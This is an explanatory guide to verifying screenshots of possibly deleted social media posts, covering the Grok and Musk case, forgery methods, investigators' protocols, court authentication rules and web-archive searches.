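# How AI assistants should reason about unverifiable screenshots and deleted content

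## What a screenshot can and cannot show

A screenshot of a social media post shows what a screen displayed at one moment, or what somebody wants others to think it displayed. People show these screenshots to AI assistants and ask whether the post is real. If the post is still online, one search usually answers the question. If nobody can find it, the question is harder, because the author may have deleted the post or it may never have existed, and the screenshot can look the same either way. An assistant that guesses wrong either vouches for a forgery or tells the user that a genuine post never existed, and both errors can affect the person named in the image.

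### The Musk and Miller post

On Sunday 8 June 2025, days after Elon Musk and President Trump fell out in public, a screenshot spread on Musk's platform, X. Stephen Miller, Trump's deputy chief of staff, had posted "We will take back America", and the screenshot showed Musk replying, "Just like I took your wife." Miller's wife, Katie, had just left the administration to work for Musk. A user asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, whether the reply was genuine. Grok answered that it "likely existed and was deleted", according to Gizmodo's *How to Check If That ‘Deleted’ Tweet Is Real*. Musk then joined the thread, and The Independent's *Musk is forced to correct his own AI* quotes his reply: "No, it's fake ffs. I never posted this."

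*Elon Musk Did NOT Respond 'Just like I took your wife'* (Dean Miller, 2025), published by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, gives the fullest account of the case and reproduces Grok's whole answer. The answer cited the engagement figures in the image and Musk's habit of deleting controversial posts, acknowledged that the screenshot might be fake, and concluded that "the evidence leans toward the post being real but removed". Dean Miller searched for the phrase on Musk's account and then in Bing's index, which sometimes keeps deleted posts, and found nothing. Stephen Miller's post was still live the next day, with no such reply from Musk under it.

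The image's origin is the strongest evidence that it is fake. The earliest version came from an account whose profile advertises "memes and satire tweets". The account later deleted its forgery, but an archived copy survives. Musk's denial is weaker evidence, because someone who regretted a real post might also deny it.

Grok backed down later the same Sunday, after another user urged it to do better. Atlanta Black Star's *I Never Posted This* (2025) quotes its new answer, which was that the post's "deletion and Musk's denial cast significant doubt on its authenticity". That answer still implied that a post had existed and been deleted. A month later, according to Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts*, Grok made the opposite mistake and called screenshots of one of its own deleted posts fake.

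### Attribution, truth and context

"Is this real?" can stand for at least three questions: whether this account published this post, whether what the post says is true, and whether the image shows the whole post, unaltered and with enough context to understand it. Users tend to conflate these questions, and a one-word answer doesn't separate them.

Attribution is the question of who published a post. Farris and Nelson (2024), in *Categorizing Social Media Screenshots for Identifying Author Misattribution*, discuss a screenshot of a post under Warren Buffett's name and say they are concerned only with whether Buffett wrote it, not with whether it is true. A correctly attributed post can be entirely false. Zaki, Nelson and Weigle (2025), in *Web Archives for Verifying Attribution in Twitter Screenshots*, give the example of a tweet by Pam Keith, a lawyer and former Democratic congressional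 candidate. In May 2022, Keith wrote that Tennessee had "just banned Plan B", a morning-after pill, and had made ordering it a crime with a $50,000 fine. Both claims were false. Dale explained for CNN, in *Tennessee didn’t ban Plan B morning-after pill*, that the law restricted the supply of abortion medication by mail and exempted patients from penalties. Plan B is not abortion medication.

By Monday afternoon, users had retweeted the claim more than 26,000 times. Keith deleted the tweet after CNN called, and Zaki and colleagues later found a copy in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of dated web page copies. A screenshot of that tweet therefore shows a false claim that the named account really posted.

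Fact-checkers mostly rate whether claims are true, not whether posts are authentic. *Tennessee passed a ban on mailing abortion pills, not emergency contraceptives* (Putterman, 2022) rated Keith's claim "False", and an assistant that found this rating might well tell the user that the tweet was a fake. But the same article quotes Keith saying that she had taken the tweet down, which implies that she had posted it.

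An accurate screenshot can also look fake if the post is edited later. On 4 October 2026, Trump posted on Truth Social about the first round of India's presidential election. The election was actually in Brazil, and Trump later edited the post to say so. Lead Stories' *REAL Screenshots Show Trump Confused Brazil And India In Post* (2026) used an archived copy from before the edit to confirm that the screenshots with "India" in them were accurate. Without that copy, anyone who compared a screenshot with the live post would have seen the same text with a different country, as if the screenshot had been doctored.

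Some screenshots are only partly genuine. In February 2025, the journalist Mehdi Hasan posted "Make American planes crash again" above a news item about a plane crash in Georgia. It was a sarcastic play on Trump's slogan and a criticism of cuts to the aviation regulator. Hasan deleted the post the next day, conceding that it was in poor taste, and published a screenshot of it while explaining why. Thompson (2026), in *Mehdi Hasan Social Media Post Did NOT Have A 9/11 Image*, examined a version that an X account posted in August 2026. It had the same caption, but the news item had been replaced with a still of the second plane about to hit the World Trade Center. That image was not part of Hasan's post, and it makes the joke far more offensive. A search for the caption would have confirmed that Hasan wrote it, but not that he posted it with that image.

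### How people make a fake

Faking a screenshot doesn't take much skill. Shayan Sardarizadeh, who covers disinformation for BBC Monitoring, described three methods in a 2022 guide republished by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists: using a photo editor, using a fake-post generator, and changing a page's code. People can now also use image-generating models.

With a photo editor, the forger starts from a screenshot of a genuine post and replaces the words, and whatever is left unedited stays authentic. The Quint, an Indian news site, investigated an edited image of a BBC News tweet about the film *The Kerala Story* and found that the BBC had tweeted at the minute shown, 19:20 on 3 May 2023, but about floods and landslides in Rwanda. A matching timestamp may therefore show only that the forger edited a screenshot of a real post.

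Fake-post generators are websites that make pictures of posts that never existed. Zaki and colleagues demonstrate one called Tweetgen with an invented NASA tweet. The user enters the account's details, the text, and the like and retweet counts, and the site returns a picture. Sardarizadeh used a similar site to produce a BBC "breaking news" tweet, with a verification tick, reporting that Joe Biden had announced his resignation. Grok treated the engagement figures in the Musk image as a reason to believe it, but anyone using these sites can enter whatever figures they like.

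Editing the page itself gives a cleaner result. A web page arrives on the reader's computer as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it, and desktop browsers include developer tools that let the reader change that code. The forger opens a genuine post, replaces the text and takes a screenshot. The fonts and spacing are right because the platform's own page produced them. The change exists only on that computer and disappears when the page reloads. Farris and Nelson call images from generators and developer tools "indistinguishable" from screenshots of real posts. They did not test that claim, and careless fakes exist, but it is hard to see what visible flaw a page edited this way would have.

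Image-generating models used to be bad at faking screenshots because they garbled text. That changed in April 2026 with ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) lists "dense text" among the things the model handles much better than its predecessors. The Atlantic's *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026) describes using the model to make more than 100 fraudulent images, including social media posts, and concludes that it "particularly excels at creating fake screenshots". Given a screenshot of a real Atlantic article, the model replaced the story with an invented one in matching layout and type. Some images contained errors, such as a receipt with the wrong state tax and a map with a car route across open water, but a short post has fewer details to get wrong than a receipt.

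All four methods produce a picture. A link to a post is the address of a record on the platform's servers, and the platform creates that record only when somebody with access to the account publishes something. Sardarizadeh points out that a forger would need Musk's password or a way to break into his account to get a working link under Musk's name. Snopes' *Yes, ‘There’s Always a Tweet’ — but Sometimes, It’s Fake* therefore gives the rule of thumb that every fake post is shared as a screenshot and not as a link.

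The rule is useful, but a screenshot without a working link isn't necessarily fake. Many genuine posts are also shared as screenshots, and a link stops working once the author deletes the post. Forgers exploit this. According to Gizmodo, the person behind the Musk fake often adds "this post has been deleted" at the bottom of an image, which gives readers a reason not to look for the original. A working link can also mislead, since it may lead to a parody account. Gizmodo's example is an account named "Robert F. Kennedy Jr. | Commentary only", and names that long can push the disclaimer out of view on a phone.

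### Why genuine posts turn up as pictures

A missing link does not prove that a screenshot is forged, because people also share screenshots for ordinary reasons. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026) describes these reasons, several of which stem from platform limitations. Facebook displays a link to a tweet as little more than a bare address, so people paste in a picture of the tweet. The quote button works on one post at a time, so people who want to show several posts side by side have to combine images. Others want to circle a word or add an arrow, and some want to criticise a post without notifying its author or adding to its reach.

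People also take screenshots because they expect the author to delete or edit the post. Zaki and colleagues describe this as a transfer of custody from the author to a reader. Of these motives, this is the most awkward for an assistant, because an honest witness would say "I saved it before they took it down," but that is also the obvious cover story for a fake.

Satire is another motive for sharing screenshots. A fake post written as a joke can only be shared as a picture, because there is no original to quote or repost. During the Microsoft outage of July 2024, a fake Southwest Airlines tweet went viral. Readers who had followed the talk about the airline's outdated computers could get the joke, but others could easily think the airline had written it. Someone who forwards the image in that belief is sincere, so a user's good faith is weak evidence that a post existed. Zaki and colleagues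 built their categories from observation and illustrated them mostly with posts by public figures. They do not estimate how common each motive is.

People delete genuine posts, often for mundane reasons. The British royal family's account misspelled the name of Princess Eugenie's fiancé, deleted the tweet and posted it again. The broadcaster Yalda Hakim wrongly announced the Queen's death, apologised and took the post down. Charlie Sheen deleted a tweet that contained a personal phone number. In all three cases, somebody had already taken a screenshot. Other people delete posts to stop harassment, and Zaki and colleagues cite research on journalists who delete tweets to limit that kind of risk.

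A post can also disappear without its author deleting it. X tells users that they may be unable to see a post because the account is protected (visible only to approved followers), has blocked them, or has been deactivated by its owner. X's *Honoring user intent*, a page for software developers, adds that the company can suspend accounts and withhold material in particular countries. inkdroid's *Delete Forensics* (2017) notes that a retweet disappears when the original does. Whether a post is visible can also depend on who is looking. A search tool that is not an approved follower cannot see a protected post, just as it cannot see a deleted one.

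Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) followed a sample of tweets from spring 2023 and found that nearly one in five were no longer publicly visible after three months. In 60% of those cases, the whole account was private, suspended or deleted. So "deleted" is often the wrong word even for a genuine post that has disappeared, and it helps to check whether the account is still visible. Musk's account was public and active on 8 June 2025, which ruled out the most common explanations for a missing post and left little besides the removal of that one reply.

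### What an assistant has to work with

An assistant that receives a screenshot has the pixels, the user's account of them, its training data and sometimes a search tool.

A screenshot of a post usually shows a name, a handle, some text, a time and a few counts. It seldom includes the post's URL, and the time is given in the time zone of whoever took the screenshot, which may be several hours from the author's. The user's account of the post is often second-hand, since the image may have come from a group chat or another platform. The assistant's training data contain nothing about events after its knowledge cutoff. For a post from last week, they can provide only background, such as how the supposed author tends to write, which a competent forger will also have studied. A search tool can reach the live web and perhaps some archives. No assistant can look at X's server records, and an ordinary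 chatbot cannot phone and ask, as CNN did with Keith.

Each of these sources is weak evidence, and the standard way to combine weak evidence is Bayes' rule. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the ratio of a hypothesis's probability to its rival's before a new finding, and the posterior odds are that ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if the rival is.

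Suppose a workshop makes bicycle lamps and one in 21 has a faulty seal, so the prior odds of a fault are 1 to 20. An inspector has a tester that buzzes for 90% of faulty lamps and 15% of good ones, so a buzz has a likelihood ratio of 90/15, or 6. If the tester buzzes, the odds of a fault rise to 6 to 20, a probability of about 23%. The lamp is probably fine, even though the tester detects 90% of faults. If the lamp had come from a bad batch in which half were faulty, the prior odds would have been 1 to 1, and the same buzz would have raised the probability to about 86%.

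The likelihood ratio needs both percentages. If the tester buzzed for 90% of good lamps as well as 90% of faulty ones, the ratio would be 1 and the inspector would learn nothing from a buzz. Grok's first answer about the Musk screenshot gave only one side of that comparison. The prior also needs a basis. The workshop uses a base rate, the share of its lamps that turn out to be faulty, which it knows because someone counted them.

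## How professional investigators verify an online post

Fact-checkers, war crimes investigators and judges all have to decide whether online posts are genuine, and all have published accounts of how they do it. An assistant can copy many of their methods, and the accounts are the closest thing to a standard for judging its answers.

### The Berkeley Protocol

The most detailed account is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center. It is for people who investigate atrocities and human rights violations using publicly available information, a practice known as open-source intelligence (OSINT). Its aim is that a video found on social media could withstand scrutiny in an international court. The Protocol sets out principles and a cycle of work that runs from searching, through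 collection and preservation, to verification and analysis. It doesn't recommend particular software.

The Protocol defines verification as "establishing the accuracy or validity of information that has been collected online", and divides it into analysis of the source, the file and the content.

In source analysis, an investigator traces the material to whoever first published it, then examines that person's posting history, affiliations, funding and likely motives. For a screenshot, the investigator looks into both the alleged author and whoever made the image, and the second is often more revealing. In the Musk case, the earliest known copy came from an account whose profile advertised satire. Investigators can identify only the earliest known copy, because an earlier public copy may have disappeared, or the image may have passed through private groups before it surfaced. The Protocol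 therefore prefers "first copy found online" to "the first copy online".

Investigators use technical analysis to look for alterations in the file and examine its metadata, the information it carries about how and when it was made. Platforms often strip metadata from uploads, and investigators then have to verify the item some other way.

Content analysis compares what the item shows with the outside world. Investigators match buildings to maps to work out where a video was filmed, and measure shadows to work out when. Neither technique helps much with a screenshot of a post, which is mostly text on a plain background. Investigators can still test whether the screenshot is complete, whether it contradicts itself, whether it fits facts that anyone can check, and whether information from elsewhere supports it.

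The Protocol also treats a missing author as "not generally critical" to authenticating an item. That makes sense for a video of an air strike, which shows the same crater whoever filmed it. But authenticating a screenshot of a post usually means establishing who wrote the post.

The Protocol's most useful advice for an assistant may be its general rule that investigators should develop "multiple working hypotheses" and favour none of them. If nobody can find a post, the author may have deleted it, somebody may have altered a real post, a parody account may have published it, or somebody may have made it up. Grok's first answer about Musk mostly collected reasons to believe that the author had deleted the post. The Protocol also warns that different search engines and search terms can give very different results, so investigators should try several before concluding that something isn't there.

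### Preservation, hashing and chain of custody

Authors and platforms remove posts, so investigators save relevant material as soon as they find it. The Protocol accepts a plain screenshot for internal notes. For material that may end up in court, the minimum is the page's URL, its HTML source code, and a capture of the full page with the date and time. Ideally, the investigator also saves the surrounding comments, any metadata, a record of who collected the material and on what machine, and a hash.

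A hash is a fixed-length string of letters and numbers that software calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one pixel gives a different one. An investigator who records the hash when collecting a file can recalculate it years later, and if the two match, nobody has altered the file since.

Chain of custody is the chronological record of who held a piece of information or evidence, when they passed it on and what they did to it. Investigators keep one untouched copy as evidence and analyze another.

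A screenshot that reaches an assistant usually comes with none of these records. The larger problem is that somebody else made the capture. An investigator who follows the Protocol opens the page and saves what the platform's server sends. A user's screenshot is somebody's claim about what a server once sent, and careful handling afterwards can't strengthen that claim. If an investigator had hashed the Musk forgery on 8 June 2025, she could prove today that her file was unchanged, but the file would still be a forgery. When the Protocol discusses the "authenticity" of a stored item, it means only that the item "remains unchanged from when it was collected".

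The rule about speed is easier for an assistant to adopt. If it finds the post still online, it can suggest that the user save a copy to a web archive before the author edits or deletes it.

### The objection from journalists

In PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026), Gisela Pérez de Acha, an investigative reporter who has taught open-source reporting at Berkeley, argues that the Protocol suits lawyers but is "of little use to journalists". She has a close connection to the Protocol, since one of her fellow teachers, Alexa Koenig, helped to coordinate it. Pérez de Acha accepts most of its principles, but finds the language barely understandable to reporters and the requirements too heavy for anyone on a tight deadline.

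She would drop two requirements for reporters, the formal chain of custody and data minimisation. She argues that reporters should archive what they find, but that holding them to a courtroom standard produces "compliance theater". Data minimisation is the rule that investigators should collect only what they need for a stated purpose. It protects a suspect's rights and a prosecutor's case, whereas reporters are concerned with whether material is relevant to the story.

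She instead proposes six commitments as a starting point. Journalists should not hack, break the law, take advantage of sources, or doxx people (publish their private details to harass or threaten them). They should check facts against multiple sources. They should also verify images before publishing them, because corrections rarely reach as many people as the original error.

She is right about custody records, and an assistant that answers in seconds is even less likely than a reporter to be preparing evidence for an international court. But the Protocol is less rigid than she suggests, since it already allows a plain screenshot when nobody plans to use it as evidence. Her case against data minimisation is also weaker for assistants, because an assistant can search a stranger's accounts on behalf of anyone who uploads a screenshot, and the stranger may be someone the public has no reason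 to know about.

### Sardarizadeh's order of checks

Sardarizadeh's guide for GIJN is much closer to what Pérez de Acha wants. It is a short series of checks that a reporter can finish in minutes, and its main example is the fake BBC tweet he made about Biden's resignation.

Investigators start by checking the live account. If the post is there, that settles who published it, provided the account belongs to the person named and nobody has edited the post since. If it isn't there, they have learned only that it isn't visible now.

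When a post is too old to find quickly by scrolling, investigators use the platform's advanced search, which can limit results by account, words and dates. The fake tweet Sardarizadeh investigated was dated 7 September. He searched the BBC account for "Biden" and found no matching tweets between 24 August and 21 September. A search that returns genuine posts from either side of the gap is more useful than an empty page, which might only mean that the search failed. Searching a day either side of the screenshot's date also helps, since time zones may differ.

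A deleted post would also be missing, so Sardarizadeh next checks web archives, which he calls "by far the best and most reliable way of checking deleted tweets". An archived copy of the account's timeline with the post on it is close to conclusive. A missing copy is harder to interpret, because archives regularly save the pages of major news organisations but may never have saved a private person's account.

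Reverse image search looks for pages where a picture has appeared before. It is best at catching old fakes. Sardarizadeh's example is a fake CNN tweet, shared by the podcast host Joe Rogan, claiming that the actor Steven Seagal was fighting alongside Russian forces in Ukraine. A search for that image leads straight to articles by fact-checkers. An existing fact-check can settle whether a post is real if its author examined the post itself and not only the claim in it. If there is no fact-check, the search may still help trace who made the image. If the search returns nothing, the image may be new.

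Sardarizadeh also suggested checking Google's cached copy of the account, but Google withdrew that feature in 2024.

Last, he checks whether the post received the news coverage he would expect if it were real. If the BBC's breaking news account had announced that the president was resigning, the story would have been on the BBC's website within minutes. Before the French election of 2022, a fake BBC tweet with an invented quotation from Emmanuel Macron went viral, and no reputable French outlet had reported the quotation. A lack of coverage is strong evidence that such a post is fake, because a real one would almost certainly have made news. It is very weak evidence about a dentist's rude reply to a neighbour, which no newspaper would report even if it were real.

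### The fake Kishi tweet

In August 2022 a screenshot circulated of a tweet in which Nobuo Kishi, a former Japanese defence minister advising the prime minister on national security, appeared to blame Ukraine for attacking the Russian-held Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Russia's embassy in London tweeted the image as a genuine comment. Kishi said it was fake and demanded its removal. According to Overt Defense's *Russia’s UK Embassy Caught Fabricating Quote From Japanese Official On Ukrainian Nuclear* (2022), Japan lodged a diplomatic protest, the embassy deleted its tweet, and the Japanese foreign ministry repeated that Kishi had never posted the comment.

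If the embassy's staff had gone through Sardarizadeh's checks, they would have found no such tweet on Kishi's account, though it could have been deleted. The lack of news coverage would have been much stronger evidence against the screenshot. Japan was supporting Ukraine, and if an adviser to its prime minister had publicly accused Kyiv of risking a nuclear disaster, the Japanese press would surely have reported it. The embassy could also have contacted Kishi's office, which it was better placed to do than most people who come across a screenshot.

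Kishi's denial deserves more weight than Musk's, because the Japanese government backed it with a formal protest and would have been badly embarrassed if someone had then produced an archived copy of the tweet.

An assistant that searched for the quotation before the embassy backed down might have found it on an official government account. That would have looked like confirmation, but there is no sign that the embassy had any evidence beyond the picture everyone else had seen. The deletion adds to the confusion, because a screenshot of the embassy's tweet accurately shows a real, deleted post with a fake one inside it.

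Overt Defense accuses the embassy of fabricating the quotation, while Sardarizadeh writes that the embassy assumed it was real. Neither gives evidence of what the staff believed. An assistant can tell a user that Kishi didn't write the tweet and leave open whether the staff knew that.

### Corroboration, comment and restraint

Corroboration is useful only if it is independent. Ten accounts that rely on one screenshot are one piece of evidence, and the Protocol lists such "circular reporting" among the hazards of online material. Amnesty International's verification checklist, which the training site Advocacy Assembly reproduces, includes questions about corroborating evidence and why the source is sharing the material.

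Pérez de Acha wants journalists to treat open-source findings as leads. Her example is an investigation by Bellingcat, a group known for open-source investigations, which located the site of an execution in 2017. Satellite images showed what appeared to be blood stains there. She would have looked for a witness or somebody who had analysed the stains before accepting that they were blood.

The most direct way to corroborate a post is to ask its alleged author. The Protocol doesn't cover this, because it defines open-source work as excluding contact with individual internet users. Journalists do it routinely, partly to check the facts and partly out of fairness, to give the person a chance to answer a damaging claim before it appears in print (the "right of reply"). An admission is usually more informative than a denial, because someone who admits to an embarrassing post is nearly always telling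 the truth, whereas someone who denies it may be lying. Silence shows very little. An assistant can't contact the person, but it can look for a public statement and tell the user if it finds none.

Investigators also record what they looked for and didn't find. Under the Protocol, they should list the unknowns at the outset, record their search terms and search engines, and report any gaps that might affect their findings. When an assistant says "I found no trace of this post," the user can't tell whether it searched the archives for an hour or ran a single query unless it explains where it looked.

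Publishing the method lets other people catch mistakes. Articles in the Japan Fact-check Center's *ファクトチェック* ("Fact-check") set out the claim, the checking process and the verdict, and link to the evidence so that readers can repeat the work.

One of these articles covers an explosion at a shopping mall in Kumamoto after an earthquake in July 2026. People on X claimed that the explosion was a terrorist attack, and by 5 August one such post had more than 190,000 views. The economy ministry had mentioned leaking gas as a possible cause, but nobody had yet established what happened. The fact-checkers concluded that the terrorism claim had no known basis, but they did not declare the explosion an accident. An assistant can likewise call a screenshot unverified, meaning that its checks neither confirmed nor refuted the post.

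### What courts require of a printout

American courts face a similar problem when a lawyer offers a printed social media page as evidence. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering the page to present enough evidence for a reasonable juror to conclude that it is what that party says it is. Meeting this low standard doesn't establish that the page is genuine. As *What Every Judge and Lawyer Needs to Know About Electronic Evidence* explains, the judge is only a gatekeeper. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, makes the final decision.

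Some printouts fail even this test. In *Griffin v. State* (2011), a Court of Appeals of Maryland case, prosecutors in a murder trial wanted to show that the defendant's girlfriend, Jessica Barber, had threatened a witness. They offered a page from MySpace, an early social network, with the words "snitches get stitches". The profile used the name "Sistasouljah", but it gave Barber's birth date and home town and had a photograph of a couple, and a police sergeant recognised her in it. Barber testified at the trial, but nobody asked her about the page.

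The court held that these details weren't enough because somebody else could have created the profile or written the comment, and it ordered a new trial. It suggested three better ways to authenticate such a page: asking the supposed author, searching her computer, or getting records from the platform.

Two of the seven judges dissented, and Maryland's test later became more lenient. In *State of Maryland v. Hayes Sample* (2020), the same court confirmed that a post is admissible if a reasonable juror could find that it is more likely than not authentic. The prosecutors had records from Facebook showing that an account registered to an email address beginning "mrsample2015" had unfriended Sample's alleged accomplice the day after the accomplice died in an attempted robbery. The account removed none of its other 174 friends in the 17 days the records covered.

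In *United States v. Zhyltsou* (2014), also known as *United States v. Vayner*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit threw out a conviction because the trial judge should not have admitted a social media profile as evidence. Prosecutors accused Aliaksandr Zhyltsou of emailing a forged birth certificate from a Gmail address that began with "azmadeuz". To link him to the address, they produced a profile from VK, a Russian social network, with his name, photograph, work details and the Skype name "Azmadeuz". The appeal judges compared the page to a flyer found on the street, which no court would attribute to Zhyltsou just because it had his Skype address on it. Details can authenticate a document if few people could have known them, but the main prosecution witness, an admitted fraudster, knew these details, and other people probably did too.

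The same reasoning applies to screenshots of posts by famous people, whose photographs, handles and usual tone are public knowledge. An assistant should give these details very little weight.

In both Griffin and Vayner, an investigator had seen the page online himself, and the courts were concerned with who had created it. A screenshot from a user raises the earlier question of whether it accurately reflects the communication. *Authentication of Digital Communications*, a UNC School of Government guide to North Carolina's version of the rule, puts that question first.

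How much proof a page needs also depends on what the party offering it claims about it. The prosecutors in Vayner first told the judge that they were offering the page only as something that existed on the internet, but they later told the jury that it was Zhyltsou's own. Johnson (2025) argues that Rule 901 requires support only for what the party claims, and not, as courts have usually supposed, for every fact on which the exhibit's relevance depends. The distinction is useful to an assistant whether or not Johnson is right about the rule, because "This image is circulating on X" needs much less support than "Musk posted this".

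Courts can accept a low bar for authenticating evidence because the other side can then challenge it in front of the jury. A user who asks an assistant about a screenshot may hear only the assistant's answer, so evidence that would barely satisfy Rule 901 does not justify telling the user that a post is real.

### What an assistant can do itself

The table assumes an assistant that can read images. Search tools vary, and some cannot open social media pages or search by image.

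| Step | What it needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the name, handle, date and text, and look for contradictions | Assistant alone | A careful fake has none |
| Ask the user where the image came from | Assistant alone | The user may not know |
| Find the live post, or search the account by date | Search tool | Cannot see deleted or protected posts |
| Look for an archived copy | Search tool | Archives miss many accounts |
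| Trace earlier copies of the image | Search tool that accepts images | New images may return nothing |
| Look for fact-checks, news coverage and public denials | Search tool | Obscure posts attract none |
| Ask the alleged author | Human | The author may lie or not reply |
| Get platform records or examine a device | Human, usually with legal powers | Rarely possible for an ordinary user |
| Explain which checks found nothing | Assistant alone | Depends on an accurate record of the searches |

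## Searching web archives for a deleted post

When an author deletes a post, the best evidence that it existed is often a dated copy in a web archive. Archives matter more as posts age. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) reports that slightly more than half of the tweets researchers had collected during 20 waves of online outrage between 2011 and 2014 were no longer public about ten years later.

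The Wayback Machine saves pages that its own software visits and pages that people submit. Each saved copy, called a capture, is labeled with the time the archive made it. Finding a capture normally requires the page's address, which screenshots seldom show. In October 2025, Zaki and colleagues at Old Dominion University published a way around this problem for tweets.

### Rebuilding the address

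Every tweet's address contains the author's handle and a long number, the post ID. The screenshot shows the handle, but nobody can guess the ID. The Wayback Machine has a public index, the CDX API, that lists every capture whose address starts with given text. A query for the address up through Pam Keith's handle returns her archived tweets, and the searcher then has to pick out the right one.

Zaki and colleagues begin with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the picture into text. Their software takes the first word starting with "@" as the handle. It ignores any "@" that stands alone, because OCR can misread a verification tick as that symbol. It takes the last valid date as the time of the post, and the text between the handle and the date as the post itself.

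The time shown in a screenshot is hard to interpret because the screenshot-taker and the author may be in different time zones. Clocks on Baker Island and in the Line Islands, the furthest apart on Earth, differ by 26 hours, so the author's clock may have been up to 26 hours ahead of or behind the displayed time. The search therefore covers captures from 26 hours before the displayed time onwards, with no end date because somebody may archive a post long after it appears.

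A margin of 26 hours either way is more than the search needs. The archive dates its captures in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and post IDs follow the same clock, so the search has to allow for the screenshot-taker's clock but not the author's time zone. The screenshot-taker's clock was at most 14 hours ahead of UTC or 12 hours behind, so a window from 14 hours before the displayed time to 12 hours after it would be enough, though the wider one only produces a longer list.

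The post ID shortens that list because Twitter has built the time of posting into each ID since November 2010. Dividing an ID by 2^22 (4,194,304) gives the number of milliseconds since a fixed moment on 4 November 2010. Old Dominion's TweetedAt tool converts IDs into times, and reversing the calculation converts a range of times into a range of IDs.

Keith's tweet about Plan B shows how much this helps. The screenshot shows the time as 11:21 PM on 7 May 2022, so the search starts at 9:21 PM on 6 May. The first query returned 16,950 entries. Every ID from within 26 hours of the displayed time begins with 1522 or 1523, and filtering for those digits cut the list to 378. Removing duplicates left 179 candidates.

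One of the 179 was the deleted tweet, which the Wayback Machine had captured early on 9 May. The archived page gives the time of posting as 3:21 AM on 8 May, and decoding the tweet's ID gives the same minute. That is four hours later than the time shown in the screenshot, as expected if somebody on the US East Coast took it.

The filter kept IDs that start with 1522 or 1523, which cover about five and a half days, from late on 4 May to midday on 10 May. Some of the 179 candidates may therefore have fallen outside the window, and decoding each ID in full would have removed any that did.

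Finally, the software opens each remaining capture and compares its text with the text from the screenshot. It scores each capture based on the longest sequence of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps. OCR also picks up words from any picture attached to the post, so the software compares the screenshot's text in progressively longer chunks and keeps the best score. The capture with the highest score counts as a match if it passes a threshold.

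The index query is a web address, so an assistant can run it itself if it can open any address, but not if it can only use a search engine.

### How well the method works

Zaki and colleagues tested how accurately software reads timestamps and handles in 4,504 screenshots of single tweets. They report 100% accuracy for timestamps and 91% for handles. The software extracted both in full from 3,945 images. It cannot use a relative time such as "1d", and it is less reliable with handles that the screenshot cuts short or that contain several underscores.

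They then ran the archive search on 1,571 screenshots with unique content. The Wayback Machine had usable copies of 69 of the tweets, captures that would not display for five, and no copies of the other 1,497. The method found 64 of the 69 with the threshold at 80% text overlap and 60 at 90%, with no false matches at either threshold.

The lack of false matches shows that the method rarely confuses one tweet with another by the same author, but it is weaker evidence that the method can detect doctored tweets. If a forger changes one word of a genuine tweet, the result could easily score above 80% because most of the text is intact. The fake version of Mehdi Hasan's post would score even higher, since its caption was genuine and only the picture had changed. Whoever runs the search still has to read the matching capture in full and compare any images.

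The test also gives a rough figure for archive coverage, the share of genuine posts of a given kind for which an archive holds a usable copy. Only 260 of the 4,504 screenshots came from a collection of images people shared on Twitter, some of them fake. The rest came from a dataset that Farris and Nelson built largely by using software to take screenshots of live posts. So at least 1,311 of the 1,571 tweets in the archive test were almost certainly genuine, and at most 69 of those, or about 5%, had a usable copy.

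A politician's tweets would probably be archived much more often than those in Farris and Nelson's sample. Most of the tweet addresses in that sample came from a 2013 dataset about the online reputations of companies and other organisations, whereas Keith was a congressional candidate whose account had thousands of index entries.

A capture of the poster's profile page can help when nobody archived the post separately, because it shows several recent posts at once, but it may not go back far enough. Lead Stories (2025) checked a tweet supposedly posted by Donald Trump at 12:01 PM on 6 November 2012, which called for the president's impeachment if the Dow fell 1,000 points in two days. The Wayback Machine had no capture of his profile from that day. The next day's capture showed several tweets from 6 November, but none from as early as 12:01 PM. The fact-checkers had to rely on other evidence,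 including that the market was rising that day, which was election day.

### What archives miss

Web archives save a page only at certain times, so a post can appear and be deleted between two captures. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told Axios that it cannot check every time a page changes (*Inside the Internet Archive's race to save federal webpages*, 2026). Sometimes it happens to save a post before it is deleted. When a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in July 2014, a page belonging to the separatist leader Igor Girkin carried a claim to have just shot down a military transport plane. According to Snopes, the claim disappeared within a couple of hours, but the Wayback Machine had already saved it.

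Instagram is much harder to search than Twitter because its post addresses don't contain the author's handle, so a searcher can't search the index for all of one person's posts. *Examining the Challenges in Archiving Instagram* (Zheng and Weigle, 2024) describes an earlier study of the singer Katy Perry, who posted the same material on several platforms. Public archives held 5,273 captures of her Twitter page and only 1,924 of her Instagram page. They held copies of about 32% of her individual Instagram posts, even though she was one of the most followed people on Instagram.

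Many Instagram captures don't show any posts. Zheng and Weigle examined 75,378 captures of the 25 most followed accounts and found that, from August 2019, the Wayback Machine often saved Instagram's login page instead of the account. Another study they cite found that only 3.34% of 2022 captures of health authorities' accounts would display. The Wayback Machine's calendar can therefore show many captures even when hardly any contain a post. Snopes advises choosing dates marked in blue, because green marks a redirect. A capture that looks blank may still be worth checking, because captions sometimes survive in the page's source code.

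Some sites deliberately block archiving. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* cites an analysis that found 23 major news sites blocking a crawler (page-collecting software) commonly used for the Wayback Machine. Reddit blocks it too. These blocks make it harder to check a supposed Reddit post or a headline that a newspaper has since changed.

Specialised collections fill a few gaps. In February 2026 the US State Department announced that it would delete all posts its official X accounts had made before Trump returned to office in January 2025. The public would have to file a freedom of information request to see the old posts. Lockdown Systems' *Preserving the US State Department's Data* (2026) describes a public backup of about 30,000 posts from the department's main account, going back to 2008. If a screenshot shows an old post from that account, the backup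 is the obvious place to look.

### Politwoops and the closing of X

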